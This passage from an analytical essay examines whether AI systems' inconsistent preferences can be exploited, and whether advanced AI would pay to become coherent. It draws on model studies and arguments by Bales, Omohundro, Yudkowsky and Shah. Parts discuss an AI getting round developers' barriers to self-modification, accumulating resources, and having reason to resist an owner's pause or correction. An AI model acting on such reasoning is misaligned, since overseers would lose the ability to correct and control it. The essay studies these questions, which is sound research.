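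It is unclear whether models' inconsistent choices come from switching between several consistent rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this on moral dilemmas and found little support for it. A single ranking of moral principles fitted most of the choices, but no model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets of dilemmas, which varied in severity and order of presentation.

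The rate of cycles also depends heavily on the task. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. Their judgements formed cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5, well above the 1 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the largest models in 2025.

### Incoherence as variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task or a different one. They give a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

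error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

| Answers, each equally likely | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 or 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 or 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

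The model that answers 10 or 12 makes half as much error as the one that always answers 12, but its error-incoherence is higher. A rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic, because bias and variance may both have fallen, with bias falling faster.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

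As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

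Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning also helped slightly, except for Sonnet 4. But a system that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first before making a second.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for the kinds of tasks they tested, which mostly had a known right answer, but they didn't measure any case in which a model had a long-term aim of its own.

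A forecaster with no variance can still be open to a Dutch book, as when a model always gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain. A model can also lose money through variance even if its forecasts within each conversation are consistent. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.4 in half its conversations and 0.6 in the others, and its probabilities for rain and no rain always add up to 1. A trader who visits twice can buy a bet on rain at the low price and sell it at the high one, and Paleka and colleagues' formula puts his profit at the same 4 cents. But if a programming assistant varies between two equally good solutions, nobody can profit from the difference.

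### Why the results point in different directions

The studies disagree about capability largely because they require different things to be consistent.

| Study | What should be consistent | Effect of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Probabilities of related events | More accurate forecasters were usually more consistent |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices among three outcomes | Fewer cycles |
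| Wang and colleagues | Choices among three questions or tasks | Fewer cycles, though the trend weakens without models that favour one position |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Choices before and after one option improves | No clear trend with size |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at the same task | Less error-incoherence on easy tasks, often more on hard ones |

A model can improve on one of these without improving on the others. Most of the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list are very different, so a model that values them roughly but consistently will produce few preference cycles. The ladders require a model to distinguish similar outcomes.

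More reasoning does not improve every kind of consistency either. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model gives the same answer to logically equivalent versions of a question. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's consistency from 60.3 to 85.4 per cent. It did not help the larger GPT-5.4 overall, because a sharp drop in consistency on questions about "all" and "some" cancelled out gains on double negatives and conditional statements.

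More capable models could even make more of the errors that people make. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In the preference tasks, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, who are often inconsistent in them.

The ranking of outcomes a model gives when questioned may not guide what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to make models work harder by offering outcomes they had ranked highly, and found no reliable effect. If a model's preferences never influence its actions, a cycle in them would not cause it any losses.

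### Taking money from a model

Finding a cycle in a model's preferences is easier than making the model lose money on it repeatedly. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps against inconsistent language models, showing that the models are exploitable. This demonstrates exploitability more directly than a count of cycles does, but the finite-loss standard also depends on what happens after the first loss.

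Recent models show the same preference reversals that economists exploited in human subjects. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 queries to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the post's illustration, a business asks a model which of two sales leads to call first. The model picks an 80 per cent chance of a $300 job over a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job. In a separate session, it puts a higher price on the riskier lead.

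A dealer could take money from this model with the same three trades that work on people. If he made them all in one conversation, the model could see the earlier trades and might refuse to repeat them, but it would have no record of them if he began a new conversation each time.

### Which learner has to stop losing?

A snapshot of a model's answers cannot show whether its losses would stop, because that depends on what can change between exploitations. If the model has fixed weights and no memory, nothing changes, and a trader can exploit it the same way in each new conversation. If the trader's questions make the model lose 6 cents per conversation on average, it will have lost about 0.06 × T dollars after T conversations. It therefore fails the finite-loss and vanishing-average standards as well as the zero-loss standard.

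The three standards are therefore equivalent for such a model, at least against a trader who can repeat a successful bet as often as he likes. Either he can never exploit it, or its losses grow in proportion to the number of conversations. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that every model that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. If that is right, no fixed model without memory meets any of the three standards against every such trader.

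Developers could give the model a record of its earlier forecasts and trades to consult before making new ones. The model could then refuse a swap that would complete a circle of trades, or make a new forecast agree with an old one. To protect all copies of the model, the record would have to cover all their conversations, or the trader could move on to another copy. Memory may not be enough, because Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more erratic over longer runs of actions. A system that works for months might avoid familiar traps but make new mistakes.

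One could also count the developer who retrains the model as part of the learner. *Revealed Rationality* reviews several experiments in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-8B before and after it was trained to forecast by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, an arbitrageur's average profit fell from 1.6 cents to 0.4 on forecasts about two events both happening, and from 1 cent to 0.3 where one event implied another. But the profit rose from 4.3 cents to 6.3 on forecasts about an event and its negation. Training can thus reduce some inconsistencies and make others worse, much as the trader with four objects could fix one cycle and create another.

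Developers could also train against exploitation itself. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model alongside a small network that acts as a trader and learns to make guaranteed profits from the model's probabilities. The model would minimize

(its loss on ordinary tasks) + λ × (the trader's expected profit),

where λ sets how much consistency matters compared with everything else. This is similar in spirit to logical induction, but without its guarantee, since the model only has to resist the traders that the network learns to imitate. A developer who cares mostly about ordinary tasks would choose a small λ and accept some remaining inconsistency.

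Total losses might grow without limit even if each version of a model improves on the last. Suppose traders exploit a model in ten million conversations before its developer replaces it, gaining 6 cents each time, or $600,000 in total. If each new version loses half as much per conversation and traders exploit it equally often, total losses across all versions stay below $1.2 million. But if use grows so that the number of exploited conversations doubles with each version, every version loses $600,000. After ten versions, total losses are $6 million and still growing, although the average loss has fallen to about 0.06 cents per conversation. The developer and its models would then meet the vanishing-average standard but not the finite-loss standard.

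The right choice of learner depends on the claim. Bales's case for the avoidance premise relies on developers keeping and improving the systems that perform well, so the learner there should include the developer. But even if this larger learner eventually stops losing money, a particular model may still have inconsistent preferences. Each version could have cyclic preferences for as long as it is in use, and the next version could have different cycles.

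The developer's interests also differ from those of the model's users. If a customer's AI system pays a broker for useless trades, the customer loses the money, and the developer has a reason to act only if the customer complains or leaves. Small losses, or losses spread over many customers, could therefore continue through many rounds of retraining.

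## Whether an advanced AI would pay to remove its remaining inconsistencies

A developer may leave small losses in place because removing them costs more than it saves. A capable AI that could alter itself would face the same choice. Suppose training and selection produce such an AI but leave it with some cyclic preferences that a dealer could exploit to take its money. Bales argues that complete immunity would probably not be worth the resources it required, while Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect strong optimization to remove the waste. Much of this disagreement depends on how often the AI would lose money, how much it would lose each time, and how many resources a repair would take.

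### When a repair pays for itself

Let *q* be the chance that an inconsistency costs the system an amount *l* in any given period. Let *d* be its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A loss next period counts *d* times as much as a loss now, a loss in the period after that counts *d*² times as much, and so on. A low *d* can reflect impatience, or a high chance that the system will not exist much longer. If nobody repairs the inconsistency, the expected loss in today's terms is

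*q·l* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *q·l*/(1 − *d*).

A repair that costs *c* once and removes the loss for good is worth making if *q·l*/(1 − *d*) is greater than *c*. If each loss *l* is 10, the discount factor *d* is 0.99 and the repair costs 5, the repair is worth making when *q* is greater than 0.005.

| Chance of a loss per period | Expected loss without a repair | Is the repair worth making? |
|---|---|---|
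| 0.001 | 1 | No |
| 0.005 | 5 | It breaks even |
| 0.01 | 10 | Yes |

If the chance is 0.001, the system does best to keep its cycle. It then loses an average of 0.01 per period for as long as it exists, so over unlimited time it would fail all three standards. Someone managing the system to maximize expected profit would accept this. Expected-utility reasoning can therefore favour leaving a violation of the expected-utility axioms unrepaired.

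### Why exploitation may be rare

Bales points out that an agent gains nothing by protecting itself against exploitation that would never happen. To take money from an AI with inconsistent preferences, an adversary has to know about the inconsistency, want to exploit it, and be able to. If the AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

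Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each period that someone knows about the flaw, a 10 per cent chance that this person wants to use it, and a 10 per cent chance that a person who wants to use it can. Then *q* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and a repair costing 5 is not worth making. If the system's source code leaks and it becomes certain that someone knows about the flaw, *q* rises to 0.01 and the repair is worth making.

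Bales also argues that consistent preferences give less protection than they seem to. Fraudsters feed people false information, investors profit from understanding the market better than others do, and nations threaten force. These methods work even on agents whose preferences satisfy every axiom, so an opponent who can't find a cycle may use one of them instead. If he would succeed in some other way 60 per cent of the time and take the same amount, the repair prevents only 40 per cent of the loss. With *q* at 0.01, it then saves 4 on average, which is less than its cost of 5. This matters most with determined opponents, since a broker who just sells swaps to willing customers may have no other method.

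### What consistency costs

Repairing an inconsistency takes effort that developers could spend on something else, such as improving the system's ability to reason about financial markets, which is Bales's example. If that improvement would earn 12 and the repair would save 10, a developer with time for only one should not choose the repair. Bales concedes that this tradeoff might disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything they wanted.

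Consistency also takes computation. Calculating expected utilities exactly becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. Some researchers argue that even acting as if one had done the calculation is intractable, because the agent must still somehow have solved the same problem. Bales does not find this decisive, because an agent can describe the world more coarsely or use an approximation. But a coarse description leaves out details that may matter, and a close approximation still takes computing time.

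This cost may recur in every period. If the system must spend *k* per period checking its choices for consistency, the total cost of the repair is *c* + *k*/(1 − *d*), so the repair pays only if

*q·l* > *k* + *c*(1 − *d*).

A system that loses 0.01 per period on average should not spend 0.02 per period to prevent it, however patient it is.

The remaining drawback is that removing a cycle means giving up one of the preferences in it. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that is shaping its successor's training. A successor with transitive preferences might prefer A to C, and so would pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

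Suppose the AI prefers C to A by enough to pay 1 for the swap, as the trader with 100 units did. When the successor pays 1 to swap C for A, the original AI counts a loss of at least 2, made up of the fee and at least 1 for the worse object. A dealer who took the AI around the whole cycle would cost it 3. So the repair does more harm than good by the original AI's preferences if the successor would make this swap more than one and a half times as often as a dealer would have completed the cycle.

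Bales notes that this argument assumes the AI cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about. The AI could also reduce the loss by giving up whichever preference matters least to it, or avoid it by keeping all three preferences and refusing to complete a circuit of trades.

Omohundro's own account of self-modification makes this drawback more serious. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that a system will deliberate carefully before changing itself, because a subtle change to its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore predicts that AI systems will protect their utility functions. A system with cyclic preferences has no utility function to protect, but any repair would change its preferences, so the same caution could lead it to leave them alone.

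Greater intelligence may also create more inconsistencies to repair. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans violate. This may be because an agent with a more detailed view of the world has more detailed preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. If an agent compares twice as many outcomes, it has about eight times as many sets of three to keep free of cycles. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* claims that no animal has the strong coherence of an expected-utility maximizer and that deep learning is unlikely to produce it. This is compatible with Stanovich's observation, since an animal can choose consistently between a few foods without one utility function for everything.

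Bales therefore expects a push toward consistency only where exploitation is likely. He suggests that an AI might act like an expected-utility maximizer mainly in situations that resemble its training, or when it faces the kinds of exploitation that humans can carry out. The repair calculation supports this view. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a repair cost of 5, a flaw is worth removing only if it loses the AI more than 0.05 per period.

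### Waste without an exploiter

An AI can also lose money when nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro describes someone with cyclic preferences among three cities who wastes time and energy driving in circles. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky describes a taxi passenger with similar preferences who spends $150 on three rides and ends up where he began, though none of the drivers needs to know his preferences.

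Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* uses "exploited" only when the agent's loss is someone else's gain. It mostly discusses dominated strategies, which leave the agent worse off than another available strategy would, whether or not anyone else benefits.

For a system that makes many routine decisions, such waste could be far more common than exploitation. Suppose an AI manages a company's data and prefers provider X to Y for speed, Y to Z for price, and Z to X for reliability. Each month, it pays 10 to switch to the provider it prefers to its current one. Because it loses this amount every month, *q* is 1. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss is 10/0.01 = 1,000, and almost any repair would be worth making.

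Bales accepts that an agent can lose money in this way, but replies that this gives the agent reason to protect itself only against losses that ordinary events would cause. Only an adversary could search for every inconsistency an AI has. The reply is correct, but there is still a strong case for removing the inconsistencies that affect an AI's daily work.

Some axiom violations are less likely to cause such losses. Another example on Arbital concerns a violation of the independence axiom. A switch determines which of two gambles a man will get: a 10 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 9 per cent chance of $5 million. He prefers the $5 million gamble and pays a cent to switch to it. Two ten-sided dice then decide the result, and both gambles pay nothing unless the first die shows a 9. If it does, the original gamble becomes a certain $1 million and the other a 90 per cent chance of $5 million.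 He now prefers the certain million, so he pays another cent to switch back.

He has lost money whatever the dice show, but only because someone offered him the switch both before the first roll and between the two rolls. Similar cases occur in ordinary life, such as paying a fee to book something and another to cancel it after hearing part of the relevant news, but they probably arise less often than routine comparisons between three providers. Pressure to avoid everyday waste might therefore remove an AI's cyclic preferences long before its violations of independence.

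### Who would make the repair

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) identifies three ways losses from inconsistency could change an AI. The AI might reform its own preferences, its makers might design or select it to be more consistent, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors.

**Competition removes small losses slowly.** Suppose two systems are equally good except that one loses an average of 0.01 per period through a cycle. If each system's results vary from period to period with a standard deviation of 5, they would have to run side by side for about two million periods before the gap in their averages was twice the typical difference due to chance. An average loss of 0.1 per period would take 20,000 periods. Until then, someone choosing between the systems by their results could easily keep the worse one.

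An AI's makers can act on a single complaint about its behavior. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting a discount that limits the owner to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for something worse than the $5 membership. An owner who noticed this would want the assistant changed, even without knowing about coherence arguments. Yudkowsky similarly argues that optimization in general can remove inconsistencies one at a time, because each has caused a visible loss.

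An AI's makers push it toward their own preferences, which is not quite the same as pushing it toward consistency. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays and pays $15 for one, although its owner would refuse to pay $13 on any day. The AI is perfectly consistent, but its owner still has a reason to change it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) notes that outside pressure favours coherence only as far as the outsiders are more coherent than the AI.

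**Self-reform requires several things at once.** AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote both pieces, lists four conditions:

- The AI can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences that the AI cannot easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the AI to give the problem priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the AI to become consistent.
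- The AI is able to change its preferences.

The third condition is not trivial. An AI that has paid to trade in a circle has lost money, which it dislikes, but it liked each trade. It could conclude that the trades were bad, or that losing the money was good. Grace thinks that incoherent agents often want to reform, but leaves open whether they should by their own standards. A separate, consistent preference for money would help, because it gives the AI a fixed measure of what the trades cost.

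### Repairing before or after a loss

Omohundro expects self-reform to remove more flaws than competition does. He argues that markets and evolution select only against flaws that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas an AI that examines its own structure will consider every possible vulnerability. It will have an incentive to remove them all, provided this doesn't take too many resources. Yudkowsky similarly requires that the AI can eliminate the behaviour with a reasonable amount of computation. Both therefore accept that a repair must be worth the resources it uses, and Bales differs from them mainly in how often he expects this to be the case.

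Uncertainty about *q* gives Omohundro's view some support. Suppose an AI finds a cycle and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that *q* is 0.001 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.1. If it never repairs the cycle, its expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so paying 5 to repair it now is better. But the AI could also wait and repair the cycle immediately after its first loss.

| Policy | Expected cost if each loss is 10 | Expected cost if each loss is 50 |
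|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Repair now | 5 | 5 |
| Repair after the first loss | 2.6 | 9.5 |

For a given *q*, waiting costs (*l* + *c*) × *q*/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)), and the table averages this over the two possible values of *q*. Waiting is the cheapest option when each loss is 10, because the first loss will probably come so late, if at all, that it counts for little. If each loss is more than about 24, the AI should make the repair at once. A sensible AI might therefore leave a known flaw alone until it causes a loss, which the zero-loss standard forbids and the finite-loss standard allows. It should not do this if the first loss could ruin it.

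Yudkowsky has another reason to expect early repairs. He argues that an advanced AI could easily find and remove in advance any inconsistency simple enough for humans to predict, and that any inconsistency significant enough for humans to care about would do enough damage to be worth removing. He excepts inconsistencies that do the AI no harm. The repair calculation suggests a wider exception, for flaws that do some harm but too rarely to justify the repair. But if humans can predict a flaw, someone can also publish it, and *q* will soon rise above 0.001 as dealers read about it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for simple, well-known flaws than for obscure ones.

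Grace and AI Impacts are more cautious. They think the pressure toward coherence is real but don't claim to know its strength, and AI Impacts allows that it may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made humans coherent. She adds that AI may differ, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and because the pressure depends on how hard it is for a given kind of mind to reform itself. Humans may also have had reasons to seem incoherent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

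### The finite-loss standard as extreme patience

An AI's patience affects which flaws are worth repairing. For example, the earlier flaw, with its 0.001 chance per period of losing 10, can be compared with one that is identical except that it disappears by itself after 300 periods, perhaps because the only dealer who knows about it leaves the market.

| Discount factor | Expected loss if the flaw lasts forever | Expected loss if it ends after 300 periods |
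|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.998 | 5 | 2.26 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 2.59 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 2.96 |

As *d* approaches 1, the expected loss from the permanent flaw grows without limit, so a patient enough agent will pay any fixed price to remove it. The expected loss from the temporary flaw stays below 3, so no agent, however patient, should pay 5 to remove it.

The same holds for other patterns of loss. As *d* approaches 1, the discounted total approaches the ordinary total. A patient enough agent would therefore pay any given price to prevent losses whose total is infinite, but only a limited price to prevent losses whose total is finite. The finite-loss standard is based on the same distinction between finite and infinite totals.

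Such an agent would also repair some flaws that the vanishing-average standard permits. For example, an agent that loses 1 unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on should pay up to about 8 units to prevent these losses if its discount factor is 0.99, and up to about 88 if it is 0.9999.

The finite-loss standard thus describes a very patient agent that gives up a fixed amount once for each repair. If staying consistent means giving something up every period, patience isn't enough, because an agent that has to give up 0.02 per period to avoid losing 0.01 should accept the loss even as *d* approaches 1. The computation and sacrificed preferences that Bales describes probably recur in this way. He could therefore grant that advanced AI will be extremely patient and still deny that it will remove every recurring loss.

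Whether real systems are patient depends partly on the length of a period. A company that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.99987, so preventing an average loss of 0.01 per day is worth about 75 to it. A daily factor of 0.99 would suit a system with a 1 per cent chance each day of being taken out of service, which would last about 100 days on average. However, if its developer carries the flaw over into later systems, the developer has a reason to repair it even when the system does not.

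### What would strengthen the pressure

If many copies of a system share a flaw and one repair corrects them all, the repair is worth making when

*N* × *q·l*/(1 − *d*) > *c*,

where *N* is the number of copies. With *q* at 0.001, the repair costing 5 is not worth making for a single copy but is worth making for six. With a million copies, it pays even if each copy has only a one in 100 million chance per period of losing 10. This assumes that whoever pays for the repair also bears the losses, which may not be true when the losses fall on users.

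Exploiters also have more reason to search for a flaw that many copies share, but developers would notice it sooner. If two systems each ran as a million independent copies, someone comparing their results could detect an average difference of 0.01 in about two periods instead of two million.

AI exploiters could search for flaws with much less effort. With a stolen copy of a system, an AI exploiter could test millions of offers in private, then use the ones that worked on every copy in service at once. The developer would have no small early loss to learn from. If 1,000 copies each lost 10 in the first attack, the total would be 10,000, far above the level at which waiting for a loss makes sense. The combination of copies and AI exploiters is therefore the strongest reason to repair flaws before anyone has used them.

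Easier self-modification would strengthen the pressure to remove inconsistencies by lowering *c*. If *c* were 0.5 instead of 5, even the flaw with an expected loss of 1 would be worth removing. Early arguments about AI relied on this possibility, on the grounds that software can change itself more easily than people can. Bales doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves to avoid exploitation. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the assumption that AI would want to improve itself.

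Even if changing the code takes little effort, a mistake could do serious damage. If a change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the system's other goals, and the system would count that damage as a loss of 10,000, the change carries an expected loss of 10. A repair that would prevent a loss of 10 is then not worth making until the system finds a safer way to test it.

Developers could also try to prevent a system from changing itself. Omohundro thinks this is hopeless, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building another program to make the changes it could not make itself. But getting around a barrier takes resources, and a system would have little reason to use 5 units of them for a repair worth 1. It would have a much stronger reason if it could also make its algorithms faster, which Omohundro expects to improve its performance forever.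 Once it had found a way to make that change, it could remove many small inconsistencies with little extra effort.

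## Goal-directed behaviour in agents that are only eventually coherent

An AI that repairs only the flaws worth repairing could stay inconsistent for a long time, and its behaviour in the meantime matters for safety. The forecast that it will gather resources and resist shutdown depends on its behaviour being goal-directed, meaning that it reliably steers toward some outcomes across varied circumstances. Goal-directed behaviour does not necessarily come with avoiding losses, contrary to what the coherence argument assumes. An agent can avoid losses without steering toward any outcome, or steer toward one while continually losing money.

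### Avoiding losses without a goal

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah starts from an agent's policy, a rule that gives its action after every possible history of the world. Whatever the policy is, the agent maximizes this utility function:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets a utility of 1, the maximum, at every step where it follows the policy. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All three maximize expected utility under this construction, but none seems to pursue a goal.

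The construction needs a small correction if an action can end the run. Suppose the policy tells a robot to switch itself off at step 5, for a total of 5 units. The robot could give up 1 unit by staying on, then earn 1 at each later step by following the policy again. The correction is to make every step after the first departure worth 0, so that disobeying at step 5 leaves the robot with only 4 units.

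The axioms don't exclude such agents because most of the axioms concern gambles. When each action has a known result, they require only a transitive ranking of histories, and anyone can construct one by putting the history the agent produces at the top.

These agents meet even the zero-loss standard when losses are measured by their own utilities. Avoiding losses therefore does not imply having a goal even under that standard, so the lack of an implication cannot result from relaxing it.

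Shah adds that there is no particular way to exploit these agents. That is true by the utilities he gives them, but the owner of the "A" agent might disagree. If a dealer keeps asking it to "accept" or "refuse" a useless trade, it accepts every time, at any price. Its L(T) stays at zero while its money runs out, because its utility function doesn't include money.

Shah answers the objection that a twitching robot is not intelligent by saying that it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but no theorem about preferences implies that.

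Bales makes the same point about an apparent money pump. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look cyclic, but perhaps it wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. If having the item it wants is worth 1 unit each time and a penny is worth 0.1, the three trades give it a net 2.7 units, whereas keeping the apple gives it 1.

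Fixing an agent's utilities is not enough to predict its behaviour if its probabilities could be anything. For example, a man who wants only money might refuse to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He still maximizes expected money if he is certain of tails. Bales concludes that a forecast needs independent reasons to expect some utilities and probabilities rather than others.

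### Caring about outcomes

The usual reply is to restrict what the agent's utility can depend on. Suppose it depends only on the agent's final fruit and final number of pennies, and the agent prefers more pennies. If the agent starts with an apple and 10 pence and ends with an apple and 7 pence, it has done worse than if it had refused every swap, under any utility function that meets these restrictions.

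The forum post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and behaving as if pursuing a goal. One way to draw this connection is to ask whether a utility function helps predict what the agent will do. If we know that an agent wants to win at chess, we can predict that it will make good moves in positions nobody has seen before, whereas we can't predict anything from the twitching robot's utility function until someone has written down all its twitches.

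Training gives some reason to expect utilities of the predictive sort. Developers often reward a model for the result it reaches, and a model that goes in circles reaches fewer good results. This argument is strong, particularly for systems trained on long tasks with a clear measure of success. It relies on facts about training, so it doesn't conflict with Shah's objection, which is only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. He points out that Omohundro's paper on basic AI drives defines an AI from the start as a system with goals. Omohundro's conclusions about resources and self-protection therefore concern how an agent pursues goals it already has.

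Caring about outcomes doesn't make an agent seek resources without limit either. A program whose only goal is to win one game of chess has little use for a larger computer once it has won. Bales contrasts this goal with a utility function that gives 1 unit for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time. The four axioms allow both goals, but the second is broad in scope and hard to satisfy, so an agent that holds it would plausibly try to survive and acquire resources.

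Coherence arguments are more informative about an agent that already has goals of some kind. AI Impacts considers a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. AI Impacts also suggests that consistency makes agents more effective. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, and it will get less done than it would under any one of them.

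AI Impacts offers these as plausible hypotheses and has not tested them. If they are right, pressure toward coherence will rarely produce a twitching robot. It will usually strengthen a weak or conflicted goal, but only in an agent that already has one.

### Losing money while pursuing a goal

Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of resources and wants as many as it can get. In each period it gains 5 per cent on what it holds, then loses 1 per cent of the result through its own inconsistencies. Its holdings grow by a factor of 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395 per period. After 50 periods it has 100 × 1.0395⁵⁰, or about 694 units, whereas an agent without these losses has about 1,147.

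The leaking agent has paid out about 158 units by then. The rest of the gap is growth it would have earned on those units. The agent leaks a share of its growing wealth, so it loses more in each period than in the one before and fails all three standards, even though it is still almost seven times as rich as when it started.

The table compares it with agents that start with the same 100 units and 5 per cent gain but lose in other ways.

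| Losses | Holdings after 50 periods | After 100 periods | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,147 | 13,150 | Zero-loss |
| 1 per cent a period for the first 50 periods | 694 | 7,956 | Finite-loss |
| 1 unit in periods 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 1,107 | 12,689 | Vanishing-average |
| 1 per cent in every period | 694 | 4,813 | None |

The agent that loses a unit in each square-numbered period fails the finite-loss standard but ends up far richer than the agent that passes. How much an agent accumulates depends on the size of its losses relative to its growth, which the standards don't measure.

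Even with the leak, the agent also has a strong reason to avoid interference. If its owner paused it for ten periods, in which it neither gained nor lost, its holdings at period 100 would be about 32 per cent lower. The same pause would leave the consistent agent's holdings about 39 per cent lower, so that agent has only a slightly stronger reason to resist.

This example shows only that an agent can have both a leak and a goal, since it assumes that the agent wants resources. It also assumes that the leak stays small. Growth would stop if the leak reached about 4.8 per cent a period, and a richer agent may well attract more determined exploiters. Finally, the example assumes that the agent's inconsistencies don't affect its investment decisions. If they made it buy and sell the same assets in circles, the 5 per cent gain might disappear.

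The agent also has no competitors. A rival that started with the same resources but had no leak would hold about 1.65 times as much as the agent after 50 periods and about 150 times as much after 500. If the two bid against each other for limited land or electricity, the leaking agent could end up with very little.

### Goals that cover only some domains

An agent may also have goals in a weaker sense than either of these accumulators. Bales suggests that AI might act like an expected-utility maximizer only in familiar or risky situations. Such an agent would pursue aims consistently in some domains and have no settled aims elsewhere.

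Chess programs come close to this. They have played better than any human for decades without making plans to take over the rest of the computer, because the computer is not part of the game they model. They could still acquire resources by accident. Suppose a program uses so much memory that the operating system closes other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more games, so training rewards using too much memory. It would be taking resources from other programs without representing that they exist.

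A specialist of this kind can meet the zero-loss standard within its domain, but problems arise when two domains share a resource. Suppose an AI schedules a company's experiments and also runs its website. As a scheduler it will sell an hour of computing time for 5, and as a webmaster it will buy one for 8. A broker who trades with both gains 3 per round, and if nothing changes, the AI fails all three standards.

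To stop the loss, the agent needs to value computing time at the same rate in both of its jobs. It would then divide the hours between them as one agent with both aims would, but it would not need a goal for anything beyond those jobs. The finite-loss standard therefore favours combining goals only where money or computing time moves between them.

A domain-limited agent will probably seek the resources its tasks require. It will probably resist correction only if its plans account for being corrected and the correction would interfere with a task. An AI that runs a laboratory for a year is more likely to meet both conditions than one that plays chess, because the laboratory AI has to plan for delays and someone might change its instructions halfway through.

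### Goals that change on reflection

An agent's goals might also change as it learns, as they would under Demski's proposal to treat values like beliefs. The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists a related project among his mentees' work. It aims to understand the relationship between a person's past, present and future selves as a mixed-motive game, in which players share some interests and conflict over others.

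Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its goal will soon change. It can choose either a specialized tool, worth 30 to its present goal and nothing to the next one, or money, worth 20 to whichever goal it then has. The right choice depends on whether it cares about its later goal.

| | Value of the tool | Value of the money |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about whichever goal it comes to have | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 20 |
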